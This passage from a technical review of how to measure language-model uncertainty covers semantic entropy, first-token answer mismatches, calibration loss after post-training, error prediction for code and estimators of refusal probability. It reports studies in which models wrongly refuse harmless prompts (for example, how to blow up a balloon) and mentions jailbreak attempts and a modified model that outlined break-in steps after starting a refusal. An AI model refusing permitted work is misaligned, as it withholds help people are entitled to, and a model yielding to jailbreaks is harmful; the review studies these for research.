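The grouping step can introduce errors. If the software fails to recognise "the French capital" and "Paris" as the same answer, semantic entropy will be too high. Researchers have adapted the grouping method to suit the task. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, had a second language model reduce each response to a short standard answer. Rakasi and colleagues grouped computer programs that behaved identically. Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) point out in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence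 Estimates for Classification* that semantic entropy adds nothing when the model only picks a class label. Each label already has its own meaning, so counting the labels is enough.

Semantic entropy doesn't help with the Australian question, because the model gives the same wrong answer almost every time. According to *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026), agreement between samples is informative when correct answers form one group and incorrect ones scatter. Common misconceptions don't meet this condition, because they lead to wrong answers that also agree.

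### When the first token is not the answer

Multiple-choice questions avoid the problem of wording only if the model starts its reply with the answer letter, and a chat model may not. Suppose that, at the first position, "Sure" has a probability of 0.90, C has 0.05, A has 0.03, and B and D have 0.01 each. After rescaling the letters' probabilities to sum to 1, C leads with 0.5. But if the model always continues "Sure" with ", the answer is" and then gives A a probability of 0.8, it will answer A at least 72% of the time. The rescaled probabilities describe only the 10% of replies that begin with a letter. A researcher could detect this problem by checking the valid mass, which is the letters' total probability before rescaling and is only 0.10 here.

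In *My Answer is C*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured how often the likeliest option letter at the first position of a model's response differs from the answer in the full text. They used a trained classifier to extract the full-text answers. They tested six chat models from the Llama 2 and Mistral families on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, and on 414 questions from opinion surveys. On MMLU, the two answers differed for 9.0% of questions with Mixtral 8x7B and 51.4% with Llama 2 7B. On the opinion questions, the mismatch reached 66.2%.

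Besides opening phrases such as "Sure", Wang and colleagues identified two causes of mismatches between the first token and the written answer. Some replies were refusals, even on MMLU, where Llama 2 7B refused every question in the moral scenarios section. The prompt could also distort the first token. When it included a sample question with "Answer: C", Llama 2 70B's first-token answer was C for about 85% of opinion questions, compared with 32.1% when the prompt told the model to start with a letter. The written answers were spread more evenly.

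The first-token and text methods can give similar accuracy but different answers to individual questions. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 53.2% by first token and 53.6% by text, although the two methods disagreed on 10.2% of questions. For other models, the accuracy differed too. *Look at the Text* (2024) reports 30.2% by first token and 50.8% by text for Google's Gemma 7B.

The first token can also make a model look less decided than it is. Wang and colleagues asked each question ten times with the options in different orders and computed the entropy of the ten choices. With the loosest instructions, the entropy for Llama 2 7B was 1.19 when they read the choices from the first token and 0.41 when they read them from the text of the answers.

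These models date from 2023 and early 2024, and the larger ones already had much lower mismatch rates, so current models probably do better. But a researcher can easily check this by generating full answers to a sample of the questions and counting how often they match the letter with the highest probability. Starting the reply with "Answer:" avoids most opening phrases, but it takes away the model's usual chance to refuse or explain.

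### What post-training does to calibration

Two early studies, by Kadavath and colleagues (2022) and OpenAI (the GPT-4 report, 2023), found that base models' option probabilities were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions. Base models have only had their initial training on text. The GPT-4 report also found that post-training, which turns a base model into an assistant, made calibration worse.

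Newer models show the same pattern. Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026), in *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of six open-weights models on MMLU, using the probabilities of the four answer letters. Instruction tuning raised accuracy by an average of 3.7 percentage points but raised the expected calibration error (ECE) by 13.1 points. Using the chat template added another 2.7 points. The increase in ECE varied a lot between models. For Llama 3.1 70B, it rose from 0.06 in the base model to 0.11 in the tuned model with the template, and for Gemma 3 4B it rose from 0.06 to 0.42. Gemma was wrong on 42% of the questions, so an ECE of 0.42 suggests that it put nearly all the probability on its chosen letter almost every time.

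Nakkiran and colleagues found a similar loss of calibration for free-text answers. They sampled repeated responses from models with 0.5 to 70 billion parameters on four datasets, grouped the responses by meaning and used the largest group's share as the measure of confidence. Base models were reliably well calibrated when they answered directly, in a word or a sentence, but not when they reasoned step by step first. Instruction-tuned models were not reliably well calibrated in either case.

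Nakkiran and colleagues base their explanation on the training objective. Suppose a base model gives 70% of its probability to its most likely answer on a set of questions, but that answer is right on only 60% of them. The model could predict the training text better by moving some probability away from that answer on all such questions. The researchers argue that ordinary training on text removes errors that are this easy to correct. To make the correction, the model must be able to predict, from the question alone, how its own answers will be distributed. They prove parts of this argument and treat the rest as a conjecture that their experiments support.

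Post-training has a different objective. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* notes that if a model is rewarded only for correct answers, a confident wrong guess is penalised no more than abstaining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) makes the same point about benchmarks, most of which give zero for both "I don't know" and a wrong answer.

Poor calibration doesn't necessarily mean poor discrimination. Rathnasuriya and Yang (2026), in *Characterizing Overconfident Failure in LLM-Based Code Generation*, tested two code models before and after instruction tuning on MBPP+, a set of 378 short Python tasks. Tuning halved OpenCoder's mean token entropy on programs that failed their tests, from 0.48 to 0.24. The AUROC of token entropy rose from 0.49 to 0.52, well within the margin of error. For DeepSeek-Coder, it rose from 0.44 to 0.57, with a 95% interval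 for the increase of 0.04 to 0.21. Tuning made both models more confident in their failed programs, but it did not worsen how well entropy ranked programs, which was already poor.

A tuned model's confidence may also depend more on how a question is phrased than a base model's does. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that paraphrasing a question affected the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version. An experimenter who samples answers to only one phrasing would miss this variation.

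### Do the measures predict errors?

The AUROC of 0.90 for GPT-4o's option probabilities is unusually high. Ackerman's values range from 0.5 to 0.75. Merdjanovska and colleagues also got modest results when they had Alibaba's Qwen3-32B classify film reviews, shopping searches and questions from an online forum. Averaged over four datasets, the probability of the label token had an AUROC of 0.62, slightly lower than that of the model's stated confidence. Agreement among four sampled labels had an AUROC of only 0.57. With four samples, the share that give the most common label can take only a few values, so many right and wrong answers tie, which pulls the AUROC towards 0.5. This result is therefore a reason to avoid very small samples, but it isn't evidence against sampling in general.

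Most recent comparisons concern code, where researchers can check correctness by running each program against tests. Rathnasuriya and Yang studied four instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on MBPP+ and on HumanEval+, which has 164 tasks. *Code Is More Than Text* (2026) covers five models with 14 to 32 billion parameters and tests one of them in four programming languages besides Python. *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026) instead describes training a separate program to predict failure from features of the model's output.

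| Study | Task and model | Measure | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Python, four models | First-token entropy | 0.47 to 0.70 |
| Rathnasuriya and Yang | Python, four models | Mean token entropy | 0.52 to 0.64 |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Mean token entropy | 0.51 to 0.62 |
| *Code Is More Than Text* | C++, Java, Go and JavaScript, Qwen3-Coder-30B | Mean of the five highest token entropies | 0.63 to 0.69 |
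| *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* | LiveCodeBench, Qwen3-Coder | Trained predictor using single-token features | 0.90 |

Rathnasuriya and Yang computed 17 measures from the generated programs. The best measure for each combination of model and test set had an AUROC between 0.60 and 0.70, but different combinations rarely had the same best measure. Part of this inconsistency is probably due to chance. Only 36 of OpenCoder's programs failed on HumanEval+, so its AUROC of 0.63 has a margin of error of about 0.11. The highest of 17 noisy estimates is also likely to be too high.

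An AUROC in this range is somewhat useful in practice for some models and useless for others. On MBPP+, Qwen2.5-Coder passed the tests on 66% of all tasks and on 80% of the quarter where its average token probability was highest. OpenCoder passed on 71% of all tasks and 67% of the equivalent quarter. On BigCodeBench, a harder set of 1,140 tasks, the relationship was reversed for two models. CodeLlama's failed programs had a higher average token probability than its successful ones (0.956 against 0.943), and none of its most confident 10% passed.

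Recalibration cannot fix this. For CodeLlama on MBPP+, Rathnasuriya and Yang fitted a curve that converts average token probability into a predicted chance of passing. The Brier score, the mean squared difference between prediction and outcome, improved from 0.459 to 0.248. But CodeLlama passed 46% of the tasks, and predicting 46% for every program would also give a score of 0.248. The adjusted probabilities were no longer overconfident, but they were almost no help in predicting which programs would fail.

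The results are probably weak partly because averaging hides the decisive tokens. For example, a model might write two programs of 200 tokens each. In the first, it is evenly split between "<" and "<=" at one position, where the entropy is 0.69 nats, and the entropy is 0.02 at every other position. In the second, the entropy is 0.03 at every position. The mean is 0.023 for the first program and 0.030 for the second, so the first looks safer despite its doubtful comparison. Averaging only the five highest entropies gives 0.15 for the first and 0.03 for the second, which reverses the order.

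In *Code Is More Than Text*, this top-five measure beat the mean in all four languages, and the single highest entropy did about as well. For Qwen3-14B, the top-five measure had an average AUROC of 0.73 over four sets of Python tasks. Rathnasuriya and Yang had less success with a related measure, the average probability of the least likely 10% of tokens. Its values for passing and failing programs overlapped heavily. Their models were smaller, and 10% of a long program is many more than five tokens, so the two results don't necessarily conflict.

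The distinction between wording and content also applies to code. When *Code Is More Than Text* restricted the top-five measure to the comments in Qwen3-14B's programs, the AUROC was 0.375, meaning that programs with more uncertain comments were more often correct. A comment can be phrased in many ways without changing what the program does, so its entropy mostly reflects uncertainty about wording. But excluding comments from the full measure slightly lowered its AUROC, from 0.728 to 0.716.

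Rakasi and colleagues compared mean token entropy with stated confidence for three small models on HumanEval, the original version of HumanEval+. After writing each program, the model gave a number from 0 to 100 for its confidence that the program would pass all the tests. The paper reports correlations with correctness instead of AUROCs. Mean token entropy had correlations of −0.42 for Llama 3.2 3B, −0.23 for Qwen2.5-Coder 3B and −0.22 for DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B. Stated confidence had correlations of −0.33, −0.09 and −0.11, in the same order.

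The paper doesn't explain why the correlations for stated confidence are negative, when confidence should be higher for correct programs. Perhaps the analysis converted confidence into uncertainty first. If so, and if the scores in each group were normally distributed with equal spread, the correlations would correspond to AUROCs of roughly 0.74, 0.68 and 0.63 for mean token entropy and 0.69, 0.57 and 0.57 for stated confidence. Mean token entropy did better for all three models, but the models are very small by current standards.

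The highest correlations in the paper, up to 0.84, are for a measure called P(True). Other researchers use that name for the probability a model gives to the word "true" when asked whether an answer is correct. In this paper, it is the share of sampled programs that pass the tests, so it depends on the same tests that define correctness and can't be computed without them.

The trained predictor's AUROC of 0.90 shows that a model's output can contain much more information about errors than simple averages capture. Models that used the whole sequence of tokens did slightly worse, at 0.87 to 0.90. But a trained predictor needs many examples with known outcomes. The simple measures varied so much between models and tasks that a researcher should also test a trained predictor on new material before relying on it there.

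### Models that reason before answering

For a model that reasons first, the entropy at the answer position is close to zero on most questions, as Ackerman observed. By the time the model reaches the answer, its reasoning usually ends in a statement such as "so the result is 12", and the final token only repeats it. Whatever uncertainty the model had affected which reasoning it wrote. In terms of entropy,

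$$H(\text{answer}) = H(\text{answer}\mid\text{reasoning}) + I(\text{answer};\text{reasoning})$$

The first term on the right is the average entropy at the answer position. The second term, the mutual information, is the uncertainty that the reasoning has already removed.

In the earlier example, seven of the ten chains of reasoning end in A and three in B. The entropy at the answer position is 0.06 nats in every chain but 0.61 nats across chains. A researcher who reads the probabilities after a single chain would therefore measure less than a tenth of the uncertainty, and would get the same 0.06 nats for a question on which all ten chains led to A.

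One alternative is to measure entropy within the reasoning itself. In *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026) trained small Qwen and Llama models to reason and averaged token entropy separately over the reasoning and the answer. For the 20% of responses with the highest entropy, they prompted the model to reconsider and try again. This improved accuracy on all three types of problem they tested, including by 8.4 percentage points on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. The result suggests that high entropy identified responses with errors the model could correct, but improvement on a second attempt is only indirect evidence that entropy distinguishes wrong answers from right ones.

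Entropy within the reasoning, like mean token entropy in ordinary text, can rise without the answer becoming less certain. This happens when a model splits probability between "therefore" and "so", or between two valid methods that lead to the same result. Measuring it also requires logprobs for the reasoning, which the commercial reasoning models don't provide.

The other alternative is to run the model repeatedly and compute the entropy over its final answers. This measure reflects only the differences in reasoning that change the answer. Nakkiran and colleagues found that calibration was unreliable after step-by-step reasoning even for base models, presumably because a model can't predict from the question alone where its reasoning will lead. So if eight runs out of ten agree, the answer may be correct much more or less often than 80% of the time. Ranking questions by this entropy may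 still be useful, but a researcher has to check that separately.

### Which measure for which format

The response format rules out many of the options.

| Response format | Suitable measure | Main check |
|---|---|---|
| One letter or label, no reasoning | Answer entropy, or the margin if the experiment tests changes of answer | Valid mass, and agreement with the written answer |
| Yes or no, no reasoning | Top-answer probability | All spellings of each answer are included |
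| Short free text | Semantic entropy | A person reviews some of the groups |
| A number | Spread of repeated answers | Extreme values |
| Long text with several claims | Semantic entropy for one claim at a time | The claims are comparable across samples |
| Code | Mean of the highest token entropies | Program length |
| Any answer after reasoning | Entropy over final answers from repeated runs | Equal numbers of runs for every question |

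Numerical answers need separate treatment because entropy doesn't depend on how far apart the answers are. A model that splits its probability evenly between 49 and 50 has the same entropy as one that splits it evenly between 49 and 500. The standard deviation of repeated answers distinguishes the two cases. Numerical errors also vary in size, so AUROC, which requires each answer to be marked right or wrong, is a poor test of whether a measure predicts them.

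Dhaliwal, Tadayon and colleagues (2026), in *From Critic to Confidence*, used a different test on Qwen3 models' estimates of the carbohydrates in meals and the prices of household appliances. They removed the least confident predictions first and tracked the average error of the rest. A better measure gives a curve closer to the best possible one, which comes from removing the largest errors first. A confidence estimate trained on the size of past errors came considerably closer than the average probability or entropy of the answer's tokens.

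Whatever the format, a pilot on questions with known answers is advisable, because the same measure can work for one model and fail for another. The pilot needs to be fairly large. With 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, the 95% interval around an AUROC of 0.65 runs from about 0.57 to 0.73. That is precise enough to tell whether the measure predicts errors better than chance, but not to choose between two measures whose AUROCs differ by a few hundredths.

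## How is refusal probability measured, and is it a sign of confidence?

When a model declines a question, the measures in the previous section describe the wording of its refusal, not of an answer. Researchers therefore estimate refusal probability separately. They either add up the probabilities of words that open a refusal (the refusal mass) or sample replies and calculate the share that are refusals (the refusal rate).

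### Four estimators

The cheapest estimator uses only the distribution over the first token of the reply. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, chose a set *R* of tokens that usually open a model's refusals and added up their probabilities:

$$P_{\text{refusal}} = \sum_{t \in R} p_t$$

The set depends on the model. For Llama 3 and Gemma it contained only "I", as in "I cannot", and for Qwen it also contained "As", as in "As an AI". Differences near 0 and 1 are hard to see on this scale, so they converted the sum to log-odds:

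$$\text{refusal metric} = \ln\frac{P_{\text{refusal}}}{1-P_{\text{refusal}}}$$

A refusal probability of 0.5 gives log-odds of 0, while 0.99 gives 4.6 and 0.999 gives 6.9. Arditi and colleagues used the log-odds to filter their prompt sets, dropping harmful instructions with negative values and harmless ones with positive values.

A second estimator is the probability of one fixed phrase:

$$P(w_1 \ldots w_m \mid x) = \prod_{j=1}^{m} p(w_j \mid x, w_1 \ldots w_{j-1})$$

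Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, used the logarithm of this probability for the phrase "I can't" in Llama-3.2-3B, a small model from Meta. They added together the probabilities of the phrase with a straight apostrophe and with a curly one.

The third estimator extends this to a list *S* of refusal sentences or openings:

$$P_{\text{refuse}}(x) = \sum_{y \in S} P(y \mid x)$$

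Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, tracked this sum while they trained Qwen2.5-1.5B to refuse harmful requests. For a harmless prompt about how hurricanes form, the sum reached about 10% in the early and middle stages of training. Most replies to that prompt would still have looked normal, so a single sample would probably not have shown this tendency to refuse.

The entries on such a list must not overlap. Lu and colleagues' list contains "I'm not able" and also a longer phrase that begins with the same words. A reply that opens with the longer phrase also opens with the shorter one, so the sum counts its probability twice. If the shorter phrase has probability 0.3 and the longer one 0.2, the sum is 0.5 when it should be 0.3. With enough overlaps, the sum could exceed 1. Deleting every entry that begins with another entry prevents the double counting. The list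 also includes "No,", which opens many ordinary answers to yes-or-no questions, so the sum can count those answers as refusals.

The fourth estimator is the refusal rate over *n* sampled replies:

$$\hat{r} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}[\text{reply } i \text{ is a refusal}]$$

A judge, usually another language model, reads each reply and decides whether it is a refusal. Keyword matching can replace the judge and takes less compute. In *Toxicity Detection for Free*, Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) sampled 100 replies per prompt from Llama 2 and counted those that started with one of several refusal keywords.

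The four estimators can differ widely for the same prompt. Suppose a model's replies open as follows:

| Opening | Probability | Rest of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| "I can't" | 0.30 | Refusal (0.24) or help after all (0.06) |
| "I cannot" | 0.12 | Refusal |
| "Sorry" | 0.10 | Refusal |
| "That would be illegal" | 0.05 | Refusal |
| "I'd be happy to" | 0.18 | Answer |
| "Sure" | 0.25 | Answer |

The tokens "I" and "Sorry" have a total probability of 0.70, but this includes replies that begin "I'd be happy to". The phrase "I can't" alone has a probability of 0.30. A list of "I can't", "I cannot" and "Sorry" gives 0.52, close to the refusal rate of 0.51 that a perfect judge would measure with unlimited samples. The two figures are close only because the list wrongly includes replies that end up helping, with a probability of 0.06, and misses refusals in other words, with a probability of 0.05,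 so the errors nearly cancel.

The choice of measure also depends on how much access researchers have to the model. The first-token sum works with any API that returns logprobs, provided the relevant tokens are among the alternatives it lists. Scoring whole phrases usually requires open weights. Researchers can measure the refusal rate for any model.

### Why the opening words carry so much of the signal

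The exact refusal probability depends on every possible first token *t*:

$$P(\text{refusal}) = \sum_t p_t \, P(\text{refusal} \mid t)$$

The first-token estimator replaces the last factor with 1 for tokens in *R* and 0 for all others. The estimate is accurate if the first token almost determines whether the reply will be a refusal.

The first token of a reply often indicates whether the model will refuse, partly because of how models learn to refuse. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, found that most responses in the safety-training data they used open with a stock refusal and then explain it. A model trained on such examples puts much of its probability on a few openings when it refuses. A model also generates each token from the text so far, so a reply that has begun "I cannot" will probably continue as a refusal. Lu and colleagues cite earlier work that found that the first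 token largely determines safety behaviour.

The probabilities of possible first tokens also contain information beyond the usual refusal words. Hu and colleagues trained a classifier on Llama 2's whole first-token distribution to detect toxic prompts in ToxicChat, a collection of user requests. With 0.1% of harmless prompts wrongly flagged, the classifier detected 42.5% of the toxic ones, compared with 8.3% using the score of the token "Cannot" alone. However, the classifier predicts whether a prompt is toxic, not whether the model will refuse it.

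Estimating refusal probability from the first token is less reliable when a reply changes course after its opening. Arditi and colleagues show a reply from a modified Qwen model that began by declining to write a script for breaking into a laboratory, then outlined the steps. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei (2026) took factual questions that Qwen3-1.7B had answered wrongly and forced its replies to start with a typical refusal opening. Only about a third became refusals, and in the rest the model went back to giving an answer. A first-token estimate of refusal probability would have been near 1 in every case.

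New wording causes the opposite error, in which a refusal is missed because it contains none of the usual phrases. Kim and Kim trained one model on explanations without stock refusals. When asked about blowing up a house, it responded "It is highly illegal and dangerous" and advised the user to seek professional help. Kim and Kim also trained models on responses with the stock refusal in the middle or at the end, where an estimator that checks only the opening would miss it.

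When a model reasons before answering, its first tokens begin a chain of reasoning. The refusal mass can be measured after the chain ends, but it applies only to that chain, as does the probability of an answer. With open weights, a researcher can average the refusal mass over many chains. For commercial reasoning models without logprobs, the refusal rate is the only option.

### How well do the estimators match actual refusals?

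Habibi and colleagues tested their phrase, "I can't", on 11,000 prompts, half of them harmful. A language model and human reviewers labelled Llama-3.2-3B's full replies and found that it refused 32% of the prompts. "I can't" accounted for about 88% of the refusals, yet its log-probability separated refused from answered prompts with an AUROC of only 0.764 on a balanced sample.

Refusals worded differently can't explain all of this gap. If every refusal that used the phrase had ranked above every answered prompt, the AUROC would have been at least 0.88, even with the other 12% of refusals ranked last. So the log-probability must often have been higher for a prompt the model answered than for one it refused with that phrase.

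In the same paper, Habibi and colleagues also fitted a regression that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from the model's internal features. The best cut-offs for separating refused from answered prompts lay between −25.7 and −28.2. The researchers take this as a sign that the phrase has a low probability even when the model refuses. But a logprob of −25.7 is a probability of less than one in a hundred billion, and a phrase that unlikely could not open most refusals. The cut-offs may reflect a poor fit, or the scored prompts may have differed in format from those used to generate the replies. Comparing the phrase's average probability over a set of prompts with the share of replies that open with it would catch such a problem, because the two should match if the replies are sampled at a temperature of 1.

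Hu and colleagues compared refusal rates with first-token scores on 100 toxic and 100 harmless prompts. When they split the prompts at the median of each measure, the two splits largely agreed. However, the refusal rate correlated only weakly with the logit of "Sorry". Both approaches detected toxic prompts with about 80% accuracy.

The refusal rate did worse when the researchers allowed few false alarms. With at most 1% of harmless prompts flagged, it detected none of the toxic prompts, while the logit of "I" detected 31%. Llama 2 apparently refused some harmless prompts in all 100 samples, and no toxic prompt could have a higher refusal rate than that, whereas token scores have no such maximum. However, 1% of 100 harmless prompts is one prompt, so one or two unusual cases could have decided this comparison.

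A model can also be trained to label its refusals. Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal Tokens*, trained Llama 3 8B to start each reply with either a refusal token or a response token. They tested it on CoCoNot, a set of 1,379 requests of which 1,000 call for a refusal. When the model produced the refusal token, a judge classed 1,019 of 1,048 replies (97%) as refusals. When it produced the response token, the judge classed 46 of 323 (14%) as refusals.

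Jain and colleagues also measured the calibration of the refusal token's probability, which here means how closely that probability matches how often the model refuses, not how often its answers are correct. They computed the expected calibration error (ECE) in three ways, before and after temperature scaling.

| Comparison | ECE before | ECE at *T* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability with how often the token appears | 0.12 | 0.11 |
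| Predicted refusal rate with judged refusal rate | 0.27 | 0.23 |
| Same, after rescaling to the lowest and highest observed refusal rates | 0.13 | 0.08 |

The first comparison should give almost no error if the software samples from the model's unmodified distribution, because a token with probability 0.8 then appears 80% of the time. The error of 0.12 presumably comes from the sampling settings or from the thresholds used to control the token. The second comparison is the relevant one for an experimenter, and its error is large. Rescaling roughly halves that error, which makes sense if the model sometimes refuses even when the refusal token has almost no probability.

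Researchers therefore need to check even a token designed for this purpose against full replies, and the check matters more for a list of ordinary openings. They can sample and judge replies to a subset of the prompts, then fit a curve that converts the log-odds of the refusal mass into a refusal rate. A single reply per prompt gives a noisy estimate of each prompt's refusal rate. When Jain and colleagues sampled five replies to each request, the five included both refusals and responses in 13% of cases with the special tokens and 19% without them.

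The judge's instructions affect the result too. Jain and colleagues' judge agreed with human labels on about 91% of 150 examples, and 12 of the 13 disagreements were qualified answers that the judge accepted but the rubric counted as refusals. For a later test, Habibi and colleagues instructed their judge to count a reply as compliance if the model refused at first but then helped. They showed the judge only the first 30 tokens, which would often be too few to show whether the model went on to help. Refusal rates from two papers are comparable only if the judges used similar rules and read similar amounts of text.

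### Policy refusal and epistemic abstention

A high refusal probability means the model will probably decline, but it doesn't show why. A model asked how to open a particular lock may refuse every time, even if it would consistently give the same correct instructions were it to answer. This kind of policy refusal doesn't indicate how confident the model is. Epistemic abstention, in which the model declines because it is unsure of the answer, is more likely to be a sign of doubt.

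The opening words of a refusal often don't show whether the model is declining to help or reporting that it lacks information. "I'm sorry, but I can't" can continue with "help with that" or with "find any record of that person". Refusal mass includes both, so separating them requires either a judge that reads the stated reason or prompts chosen to allow only one kind.

Some refusals fit neither description. CoCoNot includes requests that lack necessary details and requests for abilities the model doesn't have. In another of Jain and colleagues' examples, the question is when George Orwell wrote *The Invisible Man*. The reply that H. G. Wells wrote it, in 1897, carries the refusal token because it rejects the question's premise. Yet the reply is definite and correct, so treating it as a sign of doubt would be a mistake.

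Jain and colleagues also trained a version of the model with a separate refusal token for each of CoCoNot's five categories, one of which is safety. Blocking one token reduced refusals mainly in that token's category. The exception was the category of requests that treat the model as a person, such as by asking its opinion, because many of these requests also fitted other categories. Refusal tokens can distinguish between kinds of refusal, but only if the model has been trained to use them that way.

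A further question is whether epistemic abstention tracks uncertainty. Kazei put 784 factual questions to Qwen3-1.7B with reasoning turned off. Some were about events after the model's knowledge cutoff (the date its training data end), and nearly all of these named a year. The questions about earlier events included some on obscure facts that the model was expected to get wrong, such as who won Best Actor at the 1968 Oscars.

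| Questions | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cutoff (296) | 140 | 156 | 0 |
| After the cutoff (488) | 95 | 246 | 147 |

The model never declined questions about the period before its cutoff, although it got more than half of them wrong. Kazei concludes that the date, not the model's uncertainty, triggered the refusals. When Kazei altered the model's internal state to suppress refusals, the model answered most of the previously refused questions incorrectly, while answers that had been correct stayed correct. This model therefore usually didn't know the answer to questions it declined, but we can't infer that it knew an answer just because it gave one.

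The study is limited because Qwen3-1.7B graded its own answers, although a much larger model with web search mostly agreed with the grades. Results from such a small model also may not carry over to larger ones. Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o's decisions to abstain do depend on its confidence. Before using abstention as a confidence measure, an experimenter should at least check whether the model declines more often on questions it would otherwise get wrong, within each topic and period.

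### Refusals often have low entropy

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Instincts*, found that refusals have lower entropy than harmful answers. They ran 1,000 jailbreak attempts, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, on four models and averaged the token entropy over each reply. The result is some evidence against reading refusal as a sign of doubt, since doubt might be expected to produce high entropy.

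| Model | Safe refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.477 | 1.161 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.668 | 1.158 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.911 | 1.413 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.651 | 1.016 |

If both groups are normally distributed with equal spread, these differences correspond to AUROCs of about 0.66 to 0.76, so the groups still overlap considerably. Shen and colleagues then trained the models further, using low entropy as a reward and no labels for which replies were safe. Llama-3.1-8B's success rate against 20 kinds of jailbreak rose from 84.3% to 99.1%.

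They interpret the gap as evidence that models have an internal sense of when to refuse. A simpler explanation is that refusals use stock phrases, whose words are easy to predict, while the content of a harmful answer can be phrased in many ways. The training result fits both explanations, because rewarding predictable text would favour stock refusals whatever made them predictable. Comparing harmful answers with harmless ones of similar length and detail would help distinguish the two explanations.

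Kim and Kim's experiment supports the simpler explanation. They trained two versions of Llama-3.1-8B on the same requests. One learned to give a stock refusal followed by a reason, and the other learned to give only the reason. Both complied with 2% of the harmful requests in a standard test, but the version with stock refusals had lower first-token entropy on harmful prompts.

The same version also had lower first-token entropy on harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. In one test of such prompts, it complied with only 39%, compared with 71% for the other version. Its opening words were more predictable, but it wrongly refused more often, so its low entropy was not evidence that refusing was right.

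Kazei found similarly predictable text when Qwen3-1.7B said it did not know an answer. These admissions were fluent sentences made of high-probability tokens. The model's most confident wrong answers also had an average token probability of about 0.95, so this measure did not distinguish admissions of ignorance from confident errors.

### Separating refusal from uncertainty about the answer

The entropy over all of a model's possible replies combines three quantities. Suppose the model refuses with probability *r*. When it refuses, it uses wording *i* with probability *w*ᵢ, and when it answers, it gives answer *j* with probability *a*ⱼ. A particular refusal then has probability *rw*ᵢ and a particular answer has probability (1 − *r*)*a*ⱼ. The total entropy is

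$$H = -\sum_i r w_i \log_2 (r w_i) - \sum_j (1-r) a_j \log_2\bigl((1-r) a_j\bigr)$$

The logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms, and the *w*ᵢ and the *a*ⱼ each add up to one. Splitting the logarithms and collecting terms gives

$$H = h(r) + r\,H(\text{refusal wordings}) + (1-r)\,H(\text{answers})$$

where *h* is the binary entropy, the entropy of a choice between two outcomes:

$$h(r) = -r\log_2 r - (1-r)\log_2(1-r)$$

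The first term is uncertainty about whether the model will refuse, the second is uncertainty about how it will phrase a refusal, and the third is uncertainty about the answer. Only the entropy of the answers describes the model's confidence in what it would say, and its contribution shrinks as refusals become more likely because it is multiplied by 1 − *r*.

The table gives the terms in bits for four cases, with all wordings and answers equally likely.

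| Case | *r* | *h*(*r*) | Refusal term | Answer term | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One refusal wording, one answer | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| No refusals, two answers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| One refusal wording, eight answers | 0.99 | 0.08 | 0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Four refusal wordings, one answer | 0.99 | 0.08 | 1.98 | 0 | 2.06 |

The first two cases both have a total of 1 bit. In the first, the model is as likely to refuse as to answer, but when it answers, it always gives the same answer. In the second, it always answers but is evenly split between two answers. The total doesn't distinguish these cases, so it isn't enough for an experimenter who wants to know how easily the model's answer will change.

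The last two cases are more misleading. In the third, the model has no preference among eight answers but appears almost certain because it nearly always refuses in the same words. In the fourth, the model has a settled answer but appears very uncertain because it has four ways of refusing. Semantic entropy with all refusals in one group removes the refusal-wording term, which corrects the fourth total to 0.08 bits but leaves the first three unchanged.

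Total entropy can also rise or fall when only the model's willingness to answer changes. If the model always refuses in the same words and always gives the same answer when it does answer, entropy rises from 0 to 1 bit as the refusal probability *r* goes from 0 to 0.5, then falls back to 0 as *r* approaches 1. A prompt change that makes refusals more likely could therefore look like a loss of confidence on one question and a gain on another.

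Researchers should therefore record refusal mass, valid mass and answer entropy separately. For example, a model might put 0.40 on refusal openings, 0.55 on the permitted answers and 0.05 on everything else. The researcher would then compute answer entropy only within the 0.55. Each opening must belong to only one group. The token "I" can start either a refusal or an answer, so where it is common, the researcher has to score longer phrases or judge complete replies.

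Answer entropy is hard to measure when the model nearly always refuses. At a refusal probability of 0.99, collecting 20 answers takes about 2,000 samples on average. Starting the reply with "Answer:" avoids this, but refusal probability then has to be measured in a separate run without the prefix. The prefix may also change what the model answers, so the measured entropy may not match that of answers it gives freely.

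## Do token probabilities agree with the confidence a model states?

Studies that compare a model's verbalised confidence with its token probabilities answer by answer mostly find weak agreement. Researchers often use verbalised confidence in place of token probabilities, which only works if the two measures agree. They do this especially for commercial models that return no logprobs, because asking a model how sure it is takes one extra line in a prompt and works with any API.

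### How researchers elicit stated confidence

A prompt can ask for a number, such as a percentage, or for a phrase from a list. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, tried both. Their main prompt lists ten phrases and gives each a range of probabilities, so that "Likely" means 0.6 to 0.7. (Kumaran also led the GPT-4o study of abstention described earlier, which is a separate experiment.)

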